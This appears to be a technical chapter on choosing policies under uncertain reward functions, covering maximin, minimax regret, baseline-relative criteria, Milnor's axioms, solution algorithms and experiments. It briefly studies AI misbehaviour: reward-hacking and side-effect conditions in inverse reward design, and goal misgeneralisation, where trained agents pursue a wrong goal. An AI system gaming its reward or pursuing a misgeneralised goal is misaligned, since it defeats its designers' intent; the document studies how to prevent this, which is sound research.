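| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | A linear reward predictor gives lava an arbitrary value |
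| Classifier | The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier may label lava as a target |

In the conditions without a lava indicator, the designer's reward was 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw-observation condition, the reward predictor was fitted to 1,000 sampled examples of these three terrains.

The robot that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case avoided lava much better than a robot that took the designer's reward function literally, and it went less often to cells that one of the sensors misread. Performance with raw observations was close to that in the two simpler conditions, but the classifier condition was much harder for every method. The literal robot had many chances to find a lava cell that the classifier had labelled as a target, while the inferring robot had to infer rewards from the classifier's distorted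 output.

The experiment doesn't isolate what worst-case planning contributes, because it compared the robot with one that had no uncertainty, not with one that averaged over the same distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the planning method by comparing variants on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, so the results there may slightly overstate how well it works. The robot can only be cautious about reward functions that it can represent. The researchers note that if it perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward function would come close to the true one.

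*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method to robots that keep asking questions as they meet new environments. Until the answers have narrowed the distribution over reward functions, the robot plans with either the worst sampled reward in each state or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

An agent that penalises variance is also sensitive to the zero points and units of its candidate reward functions. With equal weight on R1 and R2 and a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, A scores 4.5 − 3.025 = 1.475 and N scores 0, so the agent acts. Subtracting 5 from every return under R2 changes the scores to −4.4 for A and −3.125 for N, so the agent does nothing. Multiplying all the original returns under both candidates by 10 also makes the agent do nothing, because the average grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold. The worst-case criteria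 at least lead to the same choice after a change of unit that all the candidates share.

### Milnor's axioms

In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor worked out systematically which changes to a decision table affect which criteria. Milnor (1954), in *Games Against Nature*, writes the options as rows and the possible states as columns, which here correspond to policies and candidate reward functions. Four of his conditions bear directly on the running example:

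- **Row adjunction.** Adding an option doesn't change the order of the others.
- **Column linearity.** Adding a constant to every entry in a column doesn't change the order.
- **Column duplication.** Listing the same column twice doesn't change the order.
- **Symmetry.** The order doesn't depend on the labels of rows or columns.

Milnor also requires that multiplying the whole table by a positive number change nothing, but he has no condition about rescaling a single column. Every criterion he considers would fail such a condition.

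The table below shows which changes can reorder the existing policies. The entries for maximin value, minimax regret and equal weights in the first three columns agree with Milnor's results. The other entries follow from the examples above and the definition of the baseline-relative criterion.

| Criterion | Adding a policy | Shifting one candidate | Listing one candidate twice | Rescaling one candidate |
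|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Improvement over a fixed baseline | No | No | No | Yes |
| Average with equal weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Maximin value and minimax regret each lack a property that the other has, and a short argument shows that no rule can have every property we might want. Suppose a rule is unaffected by added policies and by shifts, treats all policies and all candidates alike, and always prefers a policy that is better under every candidate. Compare A, which returns 10 and −1, with a hypothetical policy M that returns 4.5 under both. Subtract 4.5 from every return under R1 and add 1 to every return under R2. A now has 5.5 and 0, and M has 0 and 5.5. These are mirror images, so the rule must rank A and M equally. M is better than N under both candidates, so the rule must also prefer A to N. The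 same steps work for any numbers, so the rule must agree with an equal-weight average over the candidates. But that average changes when a candidate is listed twice, so no rule can meet all these conditions and also be unaffected by duplicates.

Equal weighting violates column duplication. Gustafsson, in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls this sensitivity to how one divides up the states the most influential objection to equal weights, but disputes it. Brafman and Tennenholtz identify a related property that maximin satisfies. If an agent takes an action when the possible states are $U$, and takes the same action when they are $W$, it also takes that action when they are $U$ and $W$ combined. When an agent has two actions and there are finitely many states, maximin can explain its behaviour if and only if the behaviour has this property.

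They illustrate the rule with a man who loves Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind. If he would eat an unmarked bar that might be Swiss or French, and one that might be Swiss or American, he must also eat one that might be any of the three. Averaging the candidate reward functions with equal weights can break this rule. If acting gains 10 under R1 and loses 6 under each of R2 and R3, the agent acts when it considers only R1 and R2 possible, or only R1 and R3, but not when it considers all three possible.

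Puppe and Schlag qualify Milnor's results, whose proofs assume that the same outcomes are possible in every state. If every outcome in a boom is better than every outcome in a recession, a rule based only on the boom's worst outcomes also satisfies the axioms Milnor used to single out maximin. To restore the result, they require some overlap between the ranges of outcomes in different states and add another axiom. The corresponding result for minimax regret also requires overlap because, although the rule uses only differences within a state, its axioms involve comparing those differences across states.

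The baseline-relative criterion avoids the conflict by violating symmetry, because it treats one row of the table as special. The axioms don't determine which row, so the designers have to choose it on grounds outside the decision problem.

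## Computing and testing the policies in imprecise-reward Markov decision processes

The running example is small enough to solve by hand because it has only three policies and two candidate reward functions. An MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has almost ten million deterministic policies, and if each of its 50 rewards can lie anywhere in an interval, it has infinitely many candidate reward functions. Solving such an MDP requires an algorithm, and the algorithms for minimax regret are usually much slower than those for the other two criteria.

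### Why two of the criteria are linear programs

Write $r$ for the list of rewards and $f$ for a policy's visitation frequencies, so that the return is $r \cdot f$. A list of non-negative numbers $f$ belongs to some policy exactly when every state $s'$ satisfies

$$\sum_a f(s',a) \;=\; \alpha(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a),$$

where $\alpha(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The left side is the discounted time that the policy spends in $s'$, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. Dividing $f(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the policy.

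Suppose that linear inequalities, written together as $Cr \le d$, define a bounded candidate set. (Such a set is called a polytope.) For a fixed policy, finding the lowest return over the set is a linear program, which means optimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value in which minimising becomes maximising. Here the dual is

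$$\max_{y \ge 0}\; -d \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\top y = -f.$$

A maximin agent also maximises over $f$, so the two maximisations merge into one linear program over $f$ and $y$. For improvement over a baseline with frequencies $f_B$, the agent solves the same program with $f - f_B$ in place of $f$ in the last constraint.

Both programs need known transitions. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews planning with uncertain transitions, where maximin planning stays tractable if the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about the others, and is NP-hard without that condition.

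The worst-case regret of a policy is the largest value of $V^*(r) - r \cdot f$ over the candidate set, where $V^*(r)$ is the best return that any policy achieves under $r$ and $r \cdot f$ is the policy's own return. Each policy's return is linear in $r$, and $V^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so both $V^*$ and the regret are convex in $r$. If the candidate set is a polytope, the regret is therefore largest at one of its corners. A search that moves from corner to corner can stop at one where the regret is higher than at its neighbours but far below the maximum. Checking every corner would avoid this, but fifty rewards that each lie in an interval give $2^{50}$ corners, more than a quadrillion.

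If the designers instead supply a short list of candidate reward functions, minimax regret is also easy to compute. They solve one ordinary MDP per candidate to find $V^*(r_i)$, then solve one linear program that minimises $\delta$ subject to $\delta \ge V^*(r_i) - r_i \cdot f$ for every $i$.

### When every reward lies in an interval

Visitation frequencies are never negative, so the worst case for any policy is that every reward is at its lower bound. A maximin agent can therefore solve an ordinary MDP with the lower bounds as rewards, and the upper bounds do not affect its choice.

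Against an agent with a baseline, the opponent sets the reward to its lower bound wherever the agent spends more time than the baseline, and to its upper bound wherever the agent spends less. Against a minimax-regret agent, the opponent also picks a rival policy, then sets the reward to its upper bound wherever the rival spends more time than the agent, and to its lower bound wherever the rival spends less.

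For example, an MDP might have a single state, a discount factor of 0.9, and two actions that both return to that state. The safe loop gives a reward of 1 per step, and the unknown loop gives a reward of $x$ per step, where $x$ is between 0 and 5.

| Policy | Return if x = 0 | Return if x = 5 | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loop | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Unknown loop | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
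| Unknown loop for 80% of discounted time | 2 | 42 | 2 | 8 |

A maximin agent stays in the safe loop. A minimax-regret agent that can't randomise takes the unknown loop, because its worst regret there is 10, compared with 40 in the safe loop. If the agent spends a share $q$ of its discounted time in the unknown loop, its regret is $40(1-q)$ when $x = 5$ and $10q$ when $x = 0$. The two regrets are equal at $q = 0.8$, where the worst regret falls to 8.

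An agent with a baseline never departs from it here, whatever the baseline is. If the agent spends a share $q$ of its time in the unknown loop and the baseline spends a share $q_B$, the agent's gain over the baseline is $10(q - q_B)(x - 1)$. The opponent chooses $x = 0$ if $q > q_B$ and $x = 5$ if $q < q_B$, so any departure risks a loss.

Raising the upper bound from 5 to 500 would make the minimax-regret agent spend 99.8% of its time in the unknown loop, so people who supply intervals for a regret calculation need to choose the upper bounds as carefully as the lower ones.

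### Constraint generation

Most corners of the candidate set never matter for the answer. Regan and Boutilier exploit this in their 2009 paper by collecting the relevant reward functions one at a time:

1. A linear program, called the master program, finds the policy with the smallest worst regret against the reward functions collected so far.
2. A subproblem searches the whole candidate set for the reward function under which that policy has the largest regret.
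3. If the regret found in step 2 equals the value from step 1, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the new reward function joins the collection, and the procedure returns to step 1.

In the two-loop example, suppose the procedure starts from the safe loop. The subproblem gives a regret of 40 at $x = 5$. With only that reward function in the collection, the master program's solution is to use only the unknown loop, with a regret of 0. The subproblem then gives a regret of 10 at $x = 0$. With both reward functions in the collection, the master program's solution is the 80% mixture, with a regret of 8. The subproblem also gives 8, so the procedure stops.

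The value from the master program never exceeds the true minimax regret, because the opponent has only a few reward functions to choose from. The regret from the subproblem is never below the minimax regret, because it is the worst-case regret of an actual policy. The gap between the two therefore bounds how far the current policy could be from the best, even if the computation stops early. On 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, this gap shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

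The subproblem is the slow part. It requires choosing both the rewards and the rival policy, and their product is not linear. Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by giving the rival an on/off variable for each state-action pair, with exactly one action on in each state. The rival's value in a state can be at most the value of the action that is on. A large constant added to the limits for the other actions makes those limits irrelevant. Everything except the on/off variables is then linear, so the subproblem is a mixed-integer program. Such programs can take exponential time, and Regan and Boutilier found the exact method feasible only for small MDPs.

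They also tried a relaxation that lets the on/off variables take fractional values, so that an ordinary linear program suffices. This makes the rival's value too high, because fractional variables loosen the constraints by part of the large constant. But the reward function it finds is still a legitimate candidate, so they discard the value and solve one ordinary MDP with that reward function. In 100 runs on random MDPs, the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average, and the error in the subproblem did not grow with the number of states.

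However, the relaxation may miss the worst reward function, so the regret it computes for a policy can be too low. It therefore gives only a lower bound on the policy's maximum regret and loses the main attraction of minimax regret, which is a guaranteed limit on the shortfall.

### Policies that are best under some candidate

The rival policy in the subproblem is always optimal for some reward function in the candidate set. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call such policies nondominated. In the running example, A and N are nondominated and H is not. With a complete list of nondominated policies, the agent can compute its worst-case regret without a mixed-integer program. For each policy on the list, a small linear program finds the reward function under which that policy beats the agent's by the most, and the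 largest of these margins is the worst-case regret.

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor had already used the list of nondominated policies in 2009. They showed that some mixture of these policies always achieves minimax regret, and they wrote the search for that mixture as one large linear program. On random MDPs with three to seven states, solving the program took more than 100 seconds once the list passed 1,000 policies. Constraint generation took about a tenth as long with the list as with a mixed-integer program.

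To build the list, Regan and Boutilier start with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary candidate reward function. They check each way of changing a listed policy by taking a different action once in one state and following the policy afterwards. If a change beats every listed policy under some candidate reward function, they add the optimal policy for that reward function. They prove that the list is complete when no change does this.

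The length of the list depends mostly on how many separate numbers the reward function contains. With 64 states and a reward function that adds up a few features, Regan and Boutilier found these averages over 20 MDPs:

| Free reward numbers | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

With the number of reward features fixed at two, the average grew only from 3.5 to 11 as the number of states rose from 4 to 64. Minimax regret therefore takes much less computation when a designer can express the reward through a few features, but those features must capture everything that matters.

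An incomplete list of policies can be good enough. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest amount, over all candidate reward functions, by which the best policy overall beats the best policy on the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that a policy computed from the incomplete list has a worst regret at most $2\epsilon$ above the minimum. This bound can be tightened to $\epsilon$, because using the incomplete list never overstates a policy's worst regret and understates it by at most $\epsilon$. With 256 states and six reward numbers, a list of 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding the policies took under two hours but has to be done only once, and each regret calculation afterwards took less than 0.4 seconds.

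In 2011 Regan and Boutilier introduced a method that gives $\epsilon$ as it runs, which the 2010 method didn't do. The candidate set divides into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within each region the error is convex, so its maximum is at a corner. Their algorithm checks the corners and adds the policy that removes the largest error. The error fell below 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000.

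### What makes the problem hard

Xu and Mannor also proved that computing the minimax-regret policy for an imprecise-reward MDP is NP-hard, even when the transitions are known and the agent may randomise. Their proof applies when inequalities define the set of candidate reward functions. If the set is instead given as a short explicit list, the linear program above is easy to solve.

If the agent may not randomise, finding a maximin or minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even with only two candidate reward functions, R1 and R2. Take some whole numbers that add up to $W$, and an MDP with one step per number. At each step the agent chooses whether to collect the number under R1 and nothing under R2, or the reverse. (Rewards at later steps are scaled up to offset discounting.) A deterministic policy therefore splits the numbers into two piles, and its returns under R1 and R2 are the two totals.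 The best possible return is $W$ under either candidate, so maximin value and minimax regret both favour the most even split. Deciding whether a perfectly even split exists is a classic NP-hard problem. An agent that may randomise can flip a fair coin at each step and expect $W/2$ under both candidates, without any search.

Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) find the same contrast for maximin planning in a model that limits how many states can deviate from their expected rewards or transitions. Earlier work had shown that the best randomised policy is easy to compute when only rewards are uncertain. Wu et al. prove that the best deterministic policy is NP-hard to compute even if only a single reward, received at the end, may deviate.

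Uncertain transitions make minimax regret hard to compute for another reason. Lutz and colleagues reduce the problem of satisfying a logical formula to minimax regret over a finite list of MDPs, one for each clause. In each MDP, the agent passes through one state per variable, its action there sets the variable to true or false, and it earns a reward once the clause is satisfied. A policy with zero regret in every MDP therefore satisfies the formula. Randomising doesn't help, because zero regret requires every possible draw of the actions to satisfy every clause.

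Their algorithm nevertheless finds the best deterministic policy exactly in many cases. It divides the policies into groups by requiring or forbidding certain actions in particular states. For each MDP on the list, it computes the best return that any policy in the group can achieve. If, in any MDP, that return is far enough below the best return without restrictions, no policy in the group can beat the best one found so far, and the algorithm drops the group.

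On 13 test problems with a five-minute limit, the method had the lowest regret on 11 and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine, compared with three for an older mixed-integer method. In a taxi problem with 501 states, its policy had a worst-case regret of 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the best alternative.

The three machine-maintenance problems are the closest to an imprecise-reward MDP, because only the costs of repair and replacement were uncertain. A simple heuristic did just as well on them. It computes the optimal policy for each candidate reward function and keeps the one with the smallest maximum regret, which takes about a second. This is some reason to try the heuristic first when the list of reward functions is short, though three versions of one problem are not much evidence.

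### Preparing a few policies in advance

Lutz and colleagues mainly study an agent that learns which MDP is right just before it acts, but can prepare only $k$ policies in advance. A rescue team, for example, can train for only a few plans, even if it sees the layout of the disaster area before it starts. In the running example, an agent that had prepared both A and N would have no regret.

The algorithm assigns the MDPs to $k$ groups and finds the best policy for each. On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one. It eliminated regret in a power-management problem and in one where an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes whose locations are uncertain. For a maintenance problem with $k = 2$, the algorithm proved its solution optimal within about 100 seconds for up to 501 states, and for up to 100 MDPs.

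The $\epsilon$ in Regan and Boutilier's work measures the same thing for uncertain rewards. It is the worst-case regret of an agent that picks the best listed policy after learning the reward function. A list that is good enough to compute minimax regret approximately therefore also lets the agent act almost optimally, if it learns the reward function before it has to choose a policy.

### The prior behind each choice

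A maximin agent chooses as if it held a least favourable prior. Syed and Schapire's argument shows that an agent seeking improvement over a baseline also chooses as if it held a prior, the one under which the baseline's regret is smallest. The same argument, in which the opponent announces a prior before the agent chooses a policy, applies to minimax regret.

Let $w_i$ be the weight that this prior puts on candidate $r_i$, and let $\bar r$ be the weighted average of the candidates. Then

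$$\min_\pi \max_i \mathrm{Reg}_{r_i}(\pi) \;=\; \max_w \Big[\sum_i w_i V^*(r_i) - V^*(\bar r)\Big].$$

The sum is the expected return of an agent that learns the right reward function before it acts, and $V^*(\bar r)$ is the best expected return of an agent that doesn't. A minimax-regret agent therefore acts as if it held the prior under which learning the right reward function would be worth the most.

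In the running example, let $p$ be the probability of R1. An agent that learns which candidate is right expects $10p$. An agent that doesn't can expect at most 0 if $p$ is below 1/11 and at most $11p - 1$ if $p$ is above it. The difference rises to 10/11 at $p = 1/11$ and then falls, so the prior that maximizes it gives R1 probability 1/11, and the minimax regret is 10/11, as before.

| Criterion | Prior probability of R1 | Value of the criterion | Probability of choosing A |
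|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | Anything up to 1/11 | Return of 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 1/11 | Regret of 10/11 | 10/11 |
| Improvement over H | 1/11 | Gain of 17/11 | 5/11 |

Minimax regret and improvement over H share a prior but lead to different policies. At $p = 1/11$, A and N both have an expected return of 0, so an agent that maximizes expected return under this prior is indifferent between all mixtures of them. Each criterion selects the mixture that gives the opponent no reason to change the prior, and that mixture depends on the criterion's reference values.

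Solving the linear program also gives the designers the prior. The solver reports a number for each constraint that shows how much the constraint affects the result, and in the regret program these numbers are the weights $w_i$. In the two-loop example they are 0.2 on $x = 5$ and 0.8 on $x = 0$, which makes the loops equally good on average. If the weights seem absurd to the designers, they have a reason to change the candidate set or the criterion. Reasonable weights don't justify either one, since the algorithm computes weights that are unfavourable, not ones that are accurate.

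*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) considers a Bayesian agent that doesn't know which prior to use, and looks for the worst-case prior over MDPs by solving a zero-sum game. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) uses minimax theorems to relate a learning agent's worst-case regret to its average regret under a prior.

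### Maximin and regret on the same problems

Regan and Boutilier's 2009 paper compares maximin and minimax-regret policies as a simulated user answers questions about the rewards. The 20 random MDPs had ten states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each reward was known only to lie in an interval around its true value, and each answer halved one interval. After every answer, the researchers computed both policies and measured their worst-case return, worst-case regret and true regret (the loss relative to the best policy under the true reward function).

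Each criterion was paired with two ways of choosing questions. One always asks about the widest reward interval. The other weights the width of each state-action pair's interval by how much time the current policy or, in the regret version, the rival policy spends on that pair.

Minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret than maximin policies. With weighted questions, their worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The procedure had then found a provably optimal policy, although the reward intervals still had 68% of their original total length. True regret was close to zero after fewer than 50 questions.

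The regret procedure with weighted questions achieved a better worst-case return than the maximin procedures, except at the very beginning. This was possible because the procedures had asked different questions and therefore faced different candidate sets. With the same answers, the maximin policy would have done at least as well, since it has the highest worst-case return by definition. The result shows that regret is a good guide to which rewards to ask about, but not that it protects better against the worst case.

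In the second, more realistic problem, a controller divides three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changes, which gives 90 states, 10 actions and 900 state-action pairs. Finding how much an allocation is worth to a server requires computationally intensive simulation. Regan and Boutilier used the relaxation here, and each calculation took less than three seconds. The regret procedure again beat maximin on all three measures, and its worst-case regret and true regret were both almost zero after 200 questions. Its questions covered about 12% of the state-action pairs, compared with about 68% for the maximin version with weighted questions.

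These tests suit minimax regret in one respect. Each reward could vary independently within its own interval, so a maximin agent planned as though all 50 or 900 rewards were at their lower bounds together. The true-regret results also describe average losses, whereas people usually choose maximin because they fear rare bad cases.

Maximin took much less computation than minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier's maximin algorithm needs only a pair of linear programs, while the exact regret method needs a mixed-integer program. With independent reward intervals, maximin could have taken even less computation, since solving one ordinary MDP with every reward at its lower bound gives the answer. Regan and Boutilier accept the extra computation for regret because the user's time matters more than the computer's.

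### Regret one step at a time

Ordinary planning algorithms compute the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Regan and Boutilier doubted that this would work for minimax regret, because the opponent could then choose new rewards at every step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes attempt it in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), for problems in which the agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost and both costs and transitions are uncertain.

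They show that within a single MDP, a policy's regret from a state is the expected regret from the next state plus a gap, which is what the agent loses by taking its chosen action now and behaving optimally from then on. They then let the opponent choose an MDP at every step. They argue that the result is exact if the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the rest, and that deterministic policies are enough in that case.

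The two-loop example contradicts this. Its only uncertain reward is independent of everything else, yet the best deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of 10, while the mixture's is 8. The example fits their setting because a 10% chance of ending after each step can replace the discount factor. The opponent sets $x$ to 5 whenever the agent is in the safe loop, for a gap of 4, and to 0 whenever it is in the unknown loop, for a gap of 1. The mixture spends 2 units of discounted time in the safe loop and 8 in the unknown one, so its computed regret is 16, although no single value of $x$ gives it more than 8. The method is better understood as giving an upper bound on worst-case regret.

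Rigter and colleagues present it as an upper bound when the uncertainties are linked, as in all their experiments. To tighten the bound, they make the opponent keep the same MDP for $n$ steps at a time. Larger values of $n$ lowered regret substantially, but computation time grows exponentially with the number of states reachable in $n$ steps.

They tested the method in three domains:

- **Medical treatment.** A patient has 20 levels of health over seven days, and the effects of three treatments vary between patients. There were 250 random problems with 15 possible MDPs each.
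- **Disaster rescue.** A robot crosses a grid without knowing exactly where the swamps and obstacles are.
- **Underwater glider.** A vehicle crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day. The 12 possible MDPs came from real forecasts of the currents on 1 May 2020.

The method generally had much lower worst-case regret than the alternatives, including a maximin policy and the optimal policy for an averaged MDP. The exception was an exact mixed-integer program for deterministic policies, which also did well but scaled poorly and didn't finish within ten minutes in the medical domain. On 100 new MDPs per problem, the method still did well in the medical and rescue domains, but the methods' results overlapped more in the glider domain.

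The comparison with maximin is weaker evidence than it looks. Rigter and colleagues scored every policy by worst-case regret, so a policy designed to minimise worst-case regret should do best on that measure, and they don't report worst-case costs. Their maximin policy also came from an algorithm that lets the opponent switch MDPs at every step, even though the true MDP stayed fixed. This makes the opponent too strong and probably makes the policy more cautious than the exact maximin policy. A fairer test would compute the exact maximin policy for the listed MDPs and compare both policies on worst-case cost as well as regret. It could also include a policy that maximises improvement over a baseline, which neither Rigter and colleagues nor Regan and Boutilier tested.

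## When every policy does badly under one candidate

A maximin agent ranks policies by their worst returns, so it has no basis for choosing when those are all equal. One candidate reward function that is bad whatever the agent does is enough to make them equal. Suppose the running example has a third candidate, R3, under which every policy returns −50.

| Policy | Returns under R1, R2, R3 | Worst return | Worst regret | Worst gain over H |
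|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, do nothing | 0, 0, −50 | −50 | 10 | −3 |
| A, act | 10, −1, −50 | −50 | 1 | 0 |
| H, present practice | 3, −2, −50 | −50 | 7 | 0 |

Adding R3 makes every policy, including every mixture, maximin-optimal, so the agent may choose any of them. Without R3, it did nothing because acting could do harm. H is now optimal too, although A does better than H under R1 and R2 and equally well under R3.

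R3 makes no difference to a minimax-regret agent. Every policy gets −50 under R3, so each has zero regret there, and the agent still acts with probability 10/11.

R3 does, however, affect an agent that maximises its guaranteed improvement over H. Every policy gains exactly 0 over H under R3, so the guaranteed gain falls from 17/11 to 0. H now ties with A, and with every mixture of A and N that chooses A at least 30% of the time, so the agent may as well continue with present practice. Every policy also has a regret of 0 under R3, but 0 is the smallest possible regret, so R3 never raises a policy's maximum regret. It does lower the guaranteed gain, because the agent could otherwise guarantee more than 0.

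A near-tie can be worse than an exact tie. If H returned −49.9 under R3, a maximin agent would choose H with certainty, to gain 0.1 under that one candidate.

Candidates like R3 can easily get into the set. If a reward function gives −5 at every step, whatever the agent does, every policy has a return of −50 when the discount factor is 0.9. This reward function is also consistent with anything an expert might do, so demonstrations alone never rule it out. If it gave +1 per step instead, a maximin agent would ignore it and go back to doing nothing.

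### One goal and many environments

The most directly relevant experiments involve uncertainty about the environment rather than the reward function. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train agents with one known goal in a set of environments, such as mazes with different layouts. The returns still form a table, with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate environment. The criteria use only this table, so the same algebra applies.

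They study goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. They compare three training objectives. Maximising expected value, as ordinary reinforcement learning aims to do, means seeking the highest average return over a fixed distribution of training environments. Minimax expected regret and maximin expected value are the usual worst-case criteria, except that an adversary chooses a distribution of environments instead of a single environment.

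Training never optimises perfectly, so the results for the first two objectives cover any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable score. An environment distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return on the right one. In the other environments, any policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing environments in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment, and let returns lie between 0 and 1.

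Theorem 1 concerns expected value. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy is approximately optimal in training but pursues the wrong goal in deployment, where its return on the right goal is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. This policy loses nothing in the ordinary environments and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the environments. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits such a policy, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

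Theorem 2 shows that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax expected regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return in deployment, whatever the mix of environments there. In this setting the agent can see which environment it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them and the minimax regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each environment. The designers don't have to identify the wrong goal beforehand, but they must be able to train the agent in distinguishing environments and reward it correctly there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those environments.

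An agent that is unsure of its reward function can't observe which candidate is the true one, so a result in the paper's appendix fits it better. When the agent can't observe the environment, the bound on its shortfall grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the minimax regret minus the smallest expected regret that any policy achieves in deployment. In the running example without R3, suppose R1 and R2 are equally likely. Always acting then has the smallest expected regret, 1/2, so $g = 10/11 - 1/2$, or about 0.41. The minimax-regret mixture has an expected value of 4.09, which is lower than the 4.5 from always acting by exactly $g$.

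### Mazes that nobody can solve

Let $v$ be the best return that any policy can achieve in the worst environment. No policy can guarantee more than $v$, so maximin gives the agent no reason to earn more than $v$ in any other environment. Theorem 4, in another appendix, shows that some maximin-optimal policy earns the lowest return that is still at least $v$ in each environment outside the worst ones. If walls cut off the cheese in one maze and returns are never negative, $v$ is 0, and maximin ranks a mouse that never looks for cheese in any maze equal to one that always finds the cheese when it can.

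The point goes back to *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), in which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained an adversary to build environments for an agent to learn in. They connected three ways of generating environments to the criteria that Milnor compared. Random generation corresponds to equal weights, minimising the agent's return corresponds to maximin value, and maximising its regret corresponds to minimax regret.

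An adversary that designs mazes to minimize an agent's return does best by making the goal unreachable. Dennis and colleagues instead trained a second agent alongside the first and rewarded the adversary with the second agent's return minus the first's, which approximates regret. Both agents score zero in an impossible maze, so the adversary gains nothing from it. It gains from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet.

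They also prove a result about tasks with clear success and failure. Suppose the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either class, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimax regret then selects a policy that does so. Failing where success was possible gives a regret of at least the gap, while the successful policy's regret never exceeds the spread within one class. An agent that is unsure of its reward function may have no such policy, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

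In tests on human-designed mazes, the regret-trained agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for maximin training and 0% for training on random mazes. In a harder maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. These figures come from five training runs with ten trials each. Success in unfamiliar mazes is a fairer measure than worst-case regret because neither maximin nor regret training optimises it directly.

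Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried maximin with newer training methods, in which the adversary stores the environments with the highest scores. For maximin, they scored each environment by the negative of the agent's return instead of by estimated regret. About 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner have no route to it, but such unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the maximin adversary's store for most training distributions. The share fell to around 50% as mazes with the cheese elsewhere became more common, although only about 7% of those are unsolvable to begin with.

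The maximin agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents hardly ever received a reward in the stored mazes and so had too little to learn from, which could also happen in a solvable maze that was too hard. Training produced incompetent agents rather than capable ones with the wrong goal. This adds a practical problem to the logical one, because the criterion permits good policies but the agents had no way to find them in training.

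### What regret-based training achieved

The main experiments used three grid worlds. Ordinary training drew environments from a fixed distribution, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing environments.

| World | Right goal | Wrong goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
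| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

Regret-based training usually worked at smaller shares, because the adversary found the rare distinguishing mazes and presented them more often. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at a share of 1%, and some worked below that. The best method, which could edit stored mazes and computed the exact best return for each, avoided most of the misgeneralisation at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

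Outside grid worlds, designers rarely know the best possible return. A more practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze. With this estimate, the method that edits mazes did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests. Agents rarely collect many rewards by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low, which led the adversary to choose mazes poorly. The methods also failed when training contained no distinguishing mazes and the edits could not create any.

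On the dish task, ordinary training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. But the researchers had deliberately made the dish more prominent than the cheese by encoding it in six layers of the agent's observation instead of one. When the dish and the cheese had one layer each, all the methods were somewhat robust.

### When every policy has a high regret

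Minimax regret has a similar weakness. If every policy has high regret under at least one of some group of candidates, smaller regrets under the other candidates don't affect the maximum, so the agent has no reason to reduce them. The bound on the largest regret still holds, but it may be too loose to be useful.

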